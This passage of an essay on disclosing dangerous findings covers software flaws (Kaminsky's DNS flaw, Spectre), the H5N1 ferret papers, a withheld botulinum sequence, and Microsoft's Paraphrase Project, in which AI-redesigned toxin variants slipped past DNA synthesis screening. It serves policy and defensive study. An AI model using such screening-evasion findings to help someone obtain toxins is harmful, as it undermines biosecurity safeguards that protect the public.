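| 8 July | Vendors release their patches; Kaminsky asks researchers not to speculate for 30 days |
| 21 July | The details leak |
| 23 July | Working exploit code appears |
| 30 July | First confirmed attacks |
| 6 August | Kaminsky gives his planned talk |

The secrecy in July caused problems. The patch interfered with some corporate firewalls, and administrators complained that they could not weigh this disruption against a danger nobody would describe. Several well-known researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Kaminsky privately explained the flaw to two of them and convinced them it was real. Then another researcher, Halvar Flake, who thought public speculation would help people prepare, read some introductory material and posted a guess about how the flaw worked.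 The guess was more or less right, according to the timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators. The employer of one of the two researchers then published a full explanation, which it had apparently prepared in advance. It withdrew the post, but copies had already spread.

Flake's guess is a clear case of an attention hazard. An expert who had only the patch and the news that DNS had a serious new flaw needed less than two weeks to reconstruct the flaw. Willis's assurance about early notices is therefore more convincing for a large product with many possible flaws than for a narrow one where an expert would know where to look.

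In *Responsible Disclosure*, CERT's study of the case, Faber (2008) used internet traffic records to estimate how many machines remained vulnerable. Among home users, the share fell from 70% at the start of the measurements to 47% after the first weekend, and patching was largely complete within a month. Servers inside organisations improved more slowly, from 62% vulnerable to 25% a month later. The leak therefore allowed attacks while many machines were still vulnerable. Faber concluded that the planned 30 days would have been enough, and that the 14 weeks of secret preparation had added very little risk. But the second conclusion relies on hindsight, since an earlier leak would have left everyone without a patch.

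### Spectre, a flaw without a clean patch

On 1 June 2017 Project Zero told the chip designers Intel, AMD and ARM about a family of flaws in their processors (Horn, 2018). The flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, could let one program read another's data, including passwords and encryption keys. The flaws came from a technique that speeds up processors by having them start work before it is clear whether the work will be needed.

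Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing, one of only ten exceptions to its deadlines among 2,103 cases. Makers of processors, operating systems and cloud services had to prepare changes. Information began to emerge publicly in November, and disclosure came on 3 January 2018, about a week earlier than planned. CERT/CC had taken no part in the preparations. It first advised people to replace their processors, then dropped this advice a day later, according to VentureBeat (2018). CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) acknowledges that replacing processors already in use isn't practical.

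The available updates reduced the danger but slowed computers down, and some caused new problems. Art Manion of CERT/CC told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) that certain AMD computers would no longer start and that an early update for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. He advised users to consider carefully whether they needed the updates. Cloud companies, whose customers share machines, had the most to gain from updating. Most of the flaws could be fully removed only by designing new processors.

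Senators were angrier about who had been told of Spectre and Meltdown before the public. IBM was the only company that reported contacting the US government before the disclosure, according to MeriTalk. Intel had reportedly alerted customers that included Chinese companies (Nextgov, *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures*, 2018). Manion thought the process had gone reasonably well, but he said the companies had worried too much about leaks and left the defenders of critical infrastructure unprepared. The companies replied that telling one government early would be unfair to others. Manion conceded that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, but in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years, he knew of only a few leaks by organisations CERT/CC had warned.

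When a fix takes this long, setting a deadline cannot get it finished on time, and the flaw becomes harder to keep secret as more companies have to help. Extending the deadline was reasonable here because the vendors were working on the problem and the updates they eventually shipped gave real but partial protection.

### Do deadlines work?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, 2010) is the best-known study of whether publication speeds up patches. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to track how long vendors took to release each patch. Vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. They also moved faster on severe flaws. Flaws did not become public at random, so part of the difference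 could come from the kinds of flaws that became public early, but the result supports what Bugtraq's users had believed.

Project Zero's own figures also suggest that deadlines speed up fixes. By July 2025, vendors had fixed about 85% of the flaws reported since February 2015 within 90 days, and another 12% in the 14-day grace period. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years. These figures have no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so some of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes.

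More recent data come from Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list that goes with the 2025 trial. By 3 November 2026, vendors had resolved 57 of the flaws reported that year, in 0 to 101 days, with a median of 42. Another 44 were still within their deadline, and six had passed it without a fix. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and two of them had been open for 231 days. For 46 of the 57 resolved flaws, Project Zero could not say when the fix first reached a user's device.

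VulnCheck tracks software flaws with evidence of real attacks. Of the flaws it added in the first half of 2025, attackers had used 32% on or before the day of public disclosure, up from 24% in 2024. The share among all flaws is much lower, because most are never used in an attack. Where attacks began before disclosure, publication cannot have caused them.

Project Zero argues that publishing an unpatched flaw rarely helps attackers much, because its reports usually cover one step of an attack, and turning them into a reliable exploit takes considerable work. Anyone able to do that work could probably find another flaw. The argument dates from 2019, and it weakens as AI models take over more of that work.

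The other justification for deadlines is that secrecy may fail because someone else finds the same flaw. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, used data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that had developed and kept them. The exploits remained usable for an average of 6.9 years, and in a typical year outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the underlying flaws. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

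The studies probably differ because they sampled different flaws. People who keep exploits for their own use prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, while public bug reports include many easy ones. Both studies also miss attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody. Even so, either rate makes permanent secrecy hard to defend. If 5.7% of hidden flaws became public each year, about a third would be public after seven years. At 15% a year, someone else would have found about two-thirds over the same period. Waiting 90 days is much less risky, so a short delay can still be sensible. AI models that find flaws in bulk should raise these rates and shorten the delay that researchers can justify.

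### When nobody can deliver the fix

A deadline works by putting pressure on an owner who can fix the flaw. Kaminsky's flaw had no single owner, but about 150 vendors could each repair their own software, and a small group knew how to reach them. Manion told the Senate that disclosure between one researcher and one vendor is "largely a solved problem", while cases with many vendors remain unsolved. The fix must also be ready before the deadline and easy enough for people to install. Publishing a flaw adds less risk if other people are likely to find it soon.

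Old equipment often fails several of these tests. Once a manufacturer stops supporting a device, no patch will come, whatever deadline a researcher sets. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that on 5 February 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to find and remove unsupported routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of their networks. The government can order an agency to buy new routers, but a small business may not know that its router is out of date, and attackers will still learn of the flaw when it is published.

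Industrial equipment can be hard to patch even when its maker still supports it. Manion warned that operators of industrial control and other safety-critical systems should not install the Spectre updates without significant testing, since a faulty update could stop equipment that has to keep running. Such systems may stay exposed long after an office computer has updated itself. A researcher who finds a flaw in them has reason to warn the operators privately, describe protections that don't require a patch, and hold back a working exploit for longer than 90 days. CERT/CC's discretion suits these cases better than a fixed deadline, though it gives a slow manufacturer more room to ask for delay.

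## The bird flu papers and the withheld botulinum sequence

In 2011, two research groups described H5N1 bird flu viruses they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Natural H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. When operators can't patch a machine, they can often disconnect it from the network, but people had no comparable protection against the altered viruses.

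Ron Fouchier led one group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service briefing, says that NIH did not know the results could be misused until the groups had sent their papers to journals.

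### The advisory board changes its mind

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review both papers. In late 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences" in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They feared that someone could use the details to start a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918.

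The recommendation was not binding, and the government had no authority over the journals. *Nature*, which had Kawaoka's paper, and *Science*, which had Fouchier's, agreed in principle to cut the papers. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* explains that they agreed on the condition that the government find a way to give the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including both groups, paused this kind of experiment to allow a debate, initially for 60 days but eventually for a year.

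In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, including some directly involved in the research. They read the full and shortened versions under tight security and concluded that removing details would not work for these two papers. They preferred full publication, once safety experts had reviewed the conditions for continuing the research and the work had been explained to the public.

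The American board met again on 29 and 30 March. By then both groups had revised their papers, and the board heard new evidence, including a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. They disagreed mainly about whether any of the altered viruses was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The majority thought none was. The minority read Fouchier's paper as describing airborne viruses about as harmful as natural H5N1, and thought it could soon help someone do harm.

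Even the majority said the paper should leave out anything that would let someone build a virus with both properties. The board was therefore still willing to withhold information, but it had decided that these papers, as revised, did not justify it.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the board never said how much weight each of its reasons carried. But CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that one member, Michael Imperiale, said a major factor was that the details could not be shared selectively, which left an all-or-nothing choice. Another member, Michael Osterholm, voted to publish only Kawaoka's paper and complained to NIH about how it had run the review. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

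### Why partial release failed

Flu researchers had no equivalent of CERT/CC to pass sensitive details privately to the people who needed them. Someone would have had to store the withheld details, decide who qualified to see them, and stop recipients from passing them on. The recipients would have included health officials and laboratories in many countries, and some of these recipients could not have been named in advance.

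The WHO group also argued that knowledgeable scientists could work out any details removed from the papers, because the methods were not new. This objection is weaker than it seems, because removing the details would still have hindered moderately skilled attackers, who could follow instructions but not reconstruct them.

Export law caused a problem that few of those involved seem to have expected. Governments restrict exports of equipment and technical information that could be used in weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while researchers share it freely, as Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, explained in a radio report carried by WRVO (2012). Fouchier and Kawaoka lost the exemption when they agreed, as a precaution, to publish shortened versions of their papers. Each had also sent his paper to a journal in another country. The agreement therefore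 made it harder to share the full results with the foreign scientists and officials who were supposed to receive them.

The United States lifted its restrictions after the board's second vote, but the Netherlands did not. Fouchier could not give the full details at a London conference in April. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reports that a Dutch ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison if he published without a licence. The government granted the licence on 27 April. A Dutch court ruled the following year that he had needed one, but an appeal court annulled the ruling on procedural grounds in 2015. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) asks whether this put the debate back where it started.

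Researchers can still avoid export controls by publishing everything, so the law rewards those who are less careful. Two export lawyers told a committee of the US National Academies that stricter controls could make this worse by encouraging scientists to skip security reviews before publication. Elisa Harris, a researcher at the University of Maryland, was less worried. She pointed out that having to apply for a licence does not mean being refused one, and that licensing gives governments an orderly way to decide who may see the rare result that is too dangerous to publish (Harris 2016).

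Freedom-of-information law was a further obstacle. Anyone can request records from a US federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, so an agency that stored the missing details might have had to release them. Classifying the details would have prevented this, and a 1985 presidential directive makes classification the proper way to restrict federally funded basic research. But the government could not easily have shared classified results with health officials in the countries where H5N1 was circulating.

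Those countries had their own reason to object. Under an agreement adopted in 2011 after years of negotiation, countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and in return receive some of the benefits of research on them. If the results had gone only to people the United States chose, some countries might have stopped sending samples, which would have made the virus harder to track.

The board urged the government to create a secure channel quickly because it expected more dangerous results soon. The Paraphrase Project, a study of a flaw in DNA screening, eventually arranged one for its own findings.

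### Did defenders need the details?

Supporters of full publication expected the papers to improve surveillance. Laboratories could look for the same mutations in viruses taken from birds and people, judge which strains were most dangerous, and start work on vaccines sooner. The mutations Fouchier's group identified had each already been found in natural viruses, so some experts thought finding them together could give early warning of a pandemic.

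The board's minority doubted that this would help soon. Natural viruses might evolve differently, and laboratories that focused on the published changes could miss more important ones. Surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Kawaoka himself suggested watching for dangerous traits instead of particular genetic changes, which makes an exact list of changes seem less necessary.

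Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could ever spread through the air between mammals. Learning that it could gave governments a stronger reason to pay for vaccines and surveillance, and this large benefit didn't depend on the details. The board's original plan would have preserved it, but could not remove the attention hazard, because Fouchier's result had been public in general terms since September 2011.

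Opponents of publication worried most about giving an attacker a "roadmap". The Congressional Research Service replied that repeating the work would take considerable skill even with the published methods. It also found no accepted way to estimate the chances of a natural pandemic, an accident or an attack, so experts could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

Kawaoka's paper was the easier case because his virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. If the minority was right about Fouchier's virus, the board's first recommendation, to withhold the details of his paper, seems better supported than its second, to publish them. The details might have helped defenders some years later, while the warning was useful immediately. But the first recommendation depended on a channel for sharing the details with people who needed them,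 and nobody had built one.

### A toxin with an existing remedy

Biology has probably come closest to holding back details until a patch exists with a botulinum toxin that Californian researchers reported in October 2013. Botulinum toxins cause paralysis, and doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins. Scientists knew of seven types, the last discovered in 1970. California's state health department found what seemed to be an eighth, "type H", while investigating a case of botulism in an infant.

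The available antitoxins did not seem to work against the botulinum toxin. After consulting several federal agencies, the researchers published the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its usual rule that authors must put such sequences in a public database. CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, later reported the outcome.

| Date | Event |
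|---|---|
| October 2013 | The Californian team reports the toxin and withholds its sequence |
| By December 2014 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has early evidence that an existing antitoxin works, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows of it |
| December 2014 | FDA scientists publish the sequence |
| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish the evidence about the antitoxin |

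The sequence was published about 14 months after the discovery and six months before the evidence that its release was reasonably safe. The FDA had a good reason to publish, but outsiders could not have known it at the time. Developers normally patch a software flaw before its details are published.

No one had developed a new remedy in those 14 months, either. The CDC's team used an antitoxin that the FDA had recently licensed, and it worked in both mice and cell cultures. The Californians had used an older product from the Defense Department. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the older antitoxin had lost some of its potency. The delay had protected people while scientists checked whether a new remedy was needed, and they found that it wasn't.

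Paul Keim, a former chair of the biosecurity board, praised the Californians for warning the public while withholding what an attacker would need. They had also shared the bacterium with other approved laboratories under the existing rules for dangerous organisms, which allowed the CDC to test their claim. But Keim thought they should have shared it sooner, perhaps before they published. He also saw no need to withhold the sequence from those laboratories, which had to work it out again themselves, when a confidentiality agreement would have been enough. He suggested that a neutral third party could hold such data, or that researchers could agree in advance on a release date.

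A release date for the toxin sequence would have been somewhat like Project Zero's 90-day deadline, but with a different purpose. No single organisation owes the public an antitoxin, so a deadline for a biological finding would mainly make the people withholding it reconsider that decision. An antitoxin also protects people less completely than a patch, because doctors have to recognise the poisoning and have the right product in stock.

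Withholding worked better for the botulinum sequence than for the bird flu papers because the researchers had volunteered, they were dealing with one journal, and the toxin could not spread from person to person. Few laboratories needed to test it, and American rules already covered the transfer of dangerous organisms between them. The flu researchers would have had to send information to many countries, and no rules existed for doing so.

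### American rules since 2012

While the board was reconsidering the flu papers in March 2012, the US government issued its first general policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning biological research that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to review the projects they funded and plan for any risks. If a plan was not enough, they could classify the work, stop funding it, or ask the researchers to remove details voluntarily.

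The policy covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed organisms and toxins. NIH checked 785 projects that used them and found ten of concern, seven of which involved influenza. The list was easy to apply but arbitrary. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the policy would have covered the Australian mousepox experiment, because mousepox was not listed. Further policies followed in 2014, 2017 and 2024.

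In May 2025 Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for research that might make a biological agent more dangerous. On 20 July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced all four earlier policies. It drops the list of organisms and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research on any biological agent. The ban covers work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. It would almost certainly cover experiments like Fouchier's. If it is unclear whether the ban covers a project, an independent body must review the project before an agency can fund it.

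The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up that body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Universities and other institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies finish their part. Some infectious disease experts object that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, as Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026) reports.

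The new policy controls what scientists do much more tightly than what they publish. Journals "should consider" special review procedures, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Researchers who get a dangerous result by surprise must stop work and tell their funder within 24 hours, but the policy does not specify who decides whether they may publish what they have already learned. The policy only encourages privately funded institutions to follow similar rules.

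Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. Most biology tests of AI models involve no living organism, so the policy gives little guidance on what to disclose about them.

### RAND's matrix

In October 2025, Atanda and colleagues described a RAND framework that researchers who work with information instead of organisms can use. Each project team fills in two forms. The first accompanies the project proposal and takes less than half an hour. It covers what hazardous information might emerge, who could misuse it, and what benefits would be lost by holding it back. The second is due within eight weeks of the start or by the project's midpoint, whichever is sooner. It covers the likelihood of misuse and how well existing measures could prevent, detect or trace it. The team fills in both forms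 again before publication.

The answers give the project's likelihood and impact scores, which reviewers look up in a five-by-five matrix. For instance, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact falls into the intermediate group.

| Risk group | Recommended outcome |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish, but leave out hazardous methods or data |
| High | Do the research, but show the results only to people who need them |
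| Critical | Do not do the research |

Atanda and colleagues warn that such a matrix is crude when the probabilities are small. A 0.01% chance of misuse and a 1% chance both get the lowest likelihood score, but if misuse would kill a million people, the first means 100 expected deaths and the second 10,000. Under the framework, reviewers should therefore judge unlikely but severe events with particular care and perhaps calculate the expected harm directly.

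The framework improves on the 2012 process by having reviewers consider publication before the work begins. But a result in the high-risk group still needs a secure way to reach selected readers, which the flu papers lacked. One expert RAND consulted cautioned that information is very hard to control even when only the government has received it. None of the four outcomes includes a date for reconsidering the secrecy, so Keim's proposal would be a useful addition.

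### How much biologists actually withhold

Biology's publishing record is more open than its reputation for secrecy suggests. Harris found that by July 2016 the US government had asked its advisory board to review only six papers in more than a decade. Two of them, from 2005, described the reconstructed virus of the 1918 flu pandemic, and the board recommended publishing both. Harris knew of only two papers that journals had rejected because the authors and editors could not agree on removing sensitive details, and one of those authors published elsewhere. The only other cases were the two botulinum papers, which omitted the sequence.

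*Nature* has been especially firm against redaction. In 2012 its editors decided not to remove key findings from papers or share those findings only with selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, argued that other scientists could not check or build on results with crucial parts missing. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the journal sought a technical assessment of six worrying papers in 2015 and 2016 and did not reject any of them over the risk.

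These counts leave out classified research and scientists who drop a dangerous idea or never write it up, so the true amount withheld must be higher. The counts may also be low because few people were looking. In a 2011 survey of 127 editors of life science journals, only 11 had any experience with biosecurity review. Most of the journals had no written biosecurity policy, and nine in ten of those had no plans to write one. Yet nearly three-quarters of the editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity threats.

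Harris also noticed that everyone involved in these decisions has a reason to favour publication. Researchers need papers to advance their careers, members of a university's review committee may not want to obstruct a colleague who could later review their work, and editors value openness. Funding agencies are reluctant to restrict work they chose to support. Even the national advisory board depends on NIH for its money and staff.

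Secrecy is therefore more routine in software security than in biology, though disclosure deadlines usually keep it brief. Most biologists publish as soon as they can, and the few who hold something back have to improvise. AI evaluators looking for a precedent in biology can find plenty of advice to be careful but few tested procedures for deciding what to release, to whom and when.

Journals are also losing what control they had, because many biologists now post papers online before any editor or reviewer has read them. By the time a journal raises a concern about the details, anyone may already have a copy.

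## The Paraphrase Project: a flaw in DNA screening handled like a software flaw

In the Paraphrase Project, Microsoft and its partners found that AI tools could redesign a toxin so that DNA manufacturers' screening software no longer recognised it. They handled the finding by coordinated disclosure, as security researchers do with software flaws. The journal *Science* published the study in October 2025. Unlike the bird flu researchers of 2012, the team had someone to hold its sensitive details and decide who could see them.

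### What the team tested

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order largely determines the protein's shape, which largely determines what it does. Scientists who want to make a protein usually buy DNA that encodes it from a specialist manufacturer, whose screening software compares the request with known toxins and pathogens. AI design tools make this comparison less reliable because they can propose a chain whose amino acids are very different from the natural protein's but which should fold into a similar shape. Microsoft likens this to paraphrasing a sentence.

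Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, first tried the idea on ricin, a highly potent toxin. They used open-source tools to generate thousands of variants on a computer, then asked DNA manufacturers, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen them. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that up to 100% of the variants got through at two major companies. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tried 10,000 variants and recalled in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* that they passed "like a hot knife through butter".

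The team then widened the test to 72 proteins, 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. It generated roughly 76,000 variants and ran them through four screening tools. Before the fix, the tools flagged nearly all the natural proteins, but their results on the variants differed widely. Wittmann said on Microsoft's research podcast that in some cases a tool flagged barely any of the variants that seemed most likely to work. After the fix, the tools missed about 3% of variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

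Nobody made these proteins, so how many would be toxic is unknown. The team could only predict each variant's shape and compare it with the original's. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) later tested the same approach in a laboratory with harmless proteins. Variants with the right predicted shape did not necessarily work. The researchers concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein to escape screening while keeping its function.

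The original flaw was therefore probably less dangerous than the ricin result suggests. Even a design that works on paper is far from being a weapon. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that producing enough of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Testing the real toxins would show whether the designs work, but the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall warned in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it.

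The team could act before knowing whether the variants worked. Updating a screening program is cheap compared with developing a drug, so it was worth doing even if most of the variants turned out to be useless.

### Ten months of secrecy

Horvitz had intended the ricin study as a discussion case for a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, attended. According to The Tech, McKelvey held up the paper and told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute it. Horvitz also recalls that a biosecurity lead in the White House science office called the result the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. A biological zero-day is an unfixed flaw in a defence against biological threats.

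| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann find the flaw and show it to a small group |
| Within about two weeks | The main screening tools get a first fix, which covers ricin |
| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | The team spends ten months testing and improving the fixes in confidence |
| About July 2024 | DNA manufacturers around the world learn of the flaw and how to get the updated software |
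| December 2024 | The team posts a preprint without the most sensitive details |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the study |

Horvitz asked Microsoft's security executives how they handle zero-days, and on their advice he modelled the project on a computer emergency response team. The group still had to decide whom it could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the group reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. Such a person would learn little about the method, but this reasoning leaves out the attention hazard, since a skilled protein designer may never have wondered whether the screens would fail.

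The team reached the rest of the industry through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group with more than 40 members in ten countries. James Diggans, who chairs its board and runs biosecurity at Twist, presented the flaw and the fix together so that members could act immediately.

Ten months is more than three times the 90 days that Google's Project Zero gives a software company. But a deadline would have served little purpose here, because the companies that had to fix the flaw were on the team. One might matter more if someone outside the industry finds a flaw and the toolmakers are slow to respond.

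The team spent much longer deciding what to publish than developing the first fix. Wittmann estimated that the decision took a year and a half to two years, and hopes others can now move faster by copying the process.

### Who can see the details

The experts the team consulted gave contradictory advice. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that some urged full transparency, so that other scientists could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted restraint. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author of the study, heard some people argue that nobody should ever share such information, because an engineered flu could be catastrophic, and others argue that nobody could build defences without it.

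*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the team wanted to keep the wrong people from reproducing it. *Nature*'s editor had objected to redacted papers on similar grounds in 2012, but this time the team found a third party to hold the missing details.

That third party is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit where Alexanian is technical lead. For each piece of information, the authors asked how much it would help an attacker, given that the design tools were already public. They published much more in the final paper than in the preprint and sorted the rest into three tiers.

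| Restricted material | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | Would not need to set up and run the design tools |
| The sequences with their screening results | Would also know which designs had passed |
| The code | Would have the whole method ready to use |

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian wants most people with a legitimate reason to get access, including those who can explain why they have no institutional affiliation. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can dispute.

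Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement in perpetuity, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS had to stop. IBBIS can release material once the risk has subsided. This depends on someone's judgment and has no fixed date, so it is weaker than the release date Paul Keim suggested for the botulinum sequence.

Microsoft's accounts date from the launch and give no figures for applications or approvals. Those figures would help show whether the committee is too strict or too lenient. A follow-up study published in July 2026 also keeps its sensitive data with IBBIS, which is some evidence that the arrangement has lasted beyond its first paper.

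People who favour openness can fairly object that IBBIS isn't a neutral gatekeeper. Its technical lead helped write the study and Microsoft funds its work on this, so a scientist who suspects a mistake must ask one of the organisations behind the paper for the data. A reviewer with no connection to the study would be a better judge of such requests. People who favour secrecy can object that a non-disclosure agreement only restrains people who intend to honour it, and that IBBIS could not recall a leaked file.

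They might also have preferred a much shorter warning. A few years earlier, another team had used AI to design 40,000 molecules in under six hours, all of which met its criteria for nerve agents. The team announced the result as a warning but did not openly publish the structures. No patch could have fixed the problem, so the details would have done little for defenders. The Paraphrase data were more useful because developers of screening software could test their products against them. Alexanian also found that scientists who had read vaguer warnings about AI and biology were more convinced by one with data.

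### Why a software procedure worked

The flaw was in screening software, and only a few organisations had to repair it. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists 12 contributors from eight organisations, including makers of screening tools and two DNA manufacturers. By comparison, the internet flaw that Dan Kaminsky found involved about 150 vendors.

In biology, the companies that make DNA are a convenient place to install such a fix. Alexanian points out that a design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the protein or organism, and these companies can check orders at that point. Fixing the design tools would have been harder because they were open-source. Wittmann adds that a developer can look at a picture and decide that a model shouldn't produce it, but can't do the same with a protein, because the same tools serve good and bad designs.

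Attackers were probably rare too, which made a long delay less risky. Diggans said that Twist had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. This is only partly reassuring, because Twist could refer only orders that looked suspicious, and the study showed that Twist's screen could miss redesigned toxins. But AI design tools were new, so attackers can't have used them to disguise many orders over most of that decade.

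Microsoft concedes that the comparison with a zero-day "isn't perfect", because the team was looking for flaws before anyone exploited them and was not responding to an active breach. Many software flaws, including the one Kaminsky found, are also discovered before anyone exploits them. A more important difference is that a good software patch removes a flaw, while the updated screening tools only catch a larger share of dangerous orders. Diggans explained that nobody could give the tools a complete list of things to detect, because almost any known threat can be paraphrased. The updates are therefore more like improvements to a spam filter, which spammers will keep trying to get around.

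### What the patches left open

The tools still missed some variants, and nobody knows whether any of those would work. An attacker would also need laboratory tests to find out. This is one reason to restrict the list of designs that passed, because an attacker could use it to choose which ones to test.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues gave the four patched tools a harder test. Two performed well without changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers warned that these tools will fail if AI becomes able to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Screening would then have to predict what a protein does, and they found no system ready to do this. *Beyond sequence similarity*, another 2026 paper,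 proposes this kind of screening, starting with toxins.

Their paper identifies the tools only by number, so attackers can't learn from it which one is weakest, but neither can a DNA manufacturer choosing one. The manufacturers could be told privately, because they were easy to reach in 2024.

Even a perfect patch would help only with orders that someone screens. Wheeler (2024), in *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening*, noted that no country legally required DNA manufacturers to screen. A US framework published that year was meant to steer federal research money to companies that screen, but the government was rewriting it by October 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes a broader US move from voluntary practice towards legislation, with parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.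 Foreign manufacturers might adopt screening to keep their American customers.

Ricin and the other toxins are as poisonous as they were in 2023. The Paraphrase Project is therefore a poor precedent for publishing the details of a new pathogen, but a good one for reporting gaps in the systems that keep people from obtaining it.

Adam Clore of Integrated DNA Technologies, a co-author of the study, called the situation "something of an arms race", and Diggans wants the test repeated every six months. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is more pessimistic. He predicts in HotHardware's *Researchers Warn AI Can Design Zero-Day Biology Threats With Deadly Toxins* that defenders will have to retreat from DNA screening as a choke point and should start looking for others. If that happens, the next team to find a way past the screens may have no patch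 to wait for, and waiting ten months to disclose would only postpone the decision about what to publish.

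## How biology tests of AI models are reported

The Paraphrase team found a flaw that a few toolmakers could fix. Evaluators who test an AI model's knowledge of biology usually measure a general ability, which nobody can patch. But they still have to publish something, because developers rely on these tests when they tell the public a model is safe enough to release.

Two proposals from 2025 deal with what to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, sorted the contents of a biology report by who should see them. McCaslin and colleagues, all from outside the AI companies, listed what readers need to judge a result.

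### The industry's three tiers

The Forum assigns 18 items to three tiers. Eight can move to another tier, depending on what the evaluation finds. In the table, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models.

| Tier | Usually belongs here | Also here, unless the result suggests otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The public | The research question; the field of biology; an outline of the methods; who took part; the methods and results of public benchmarks; the study's limitations | Which models the evaluators tested; sample tasks; how they analysed the results; the main findings |
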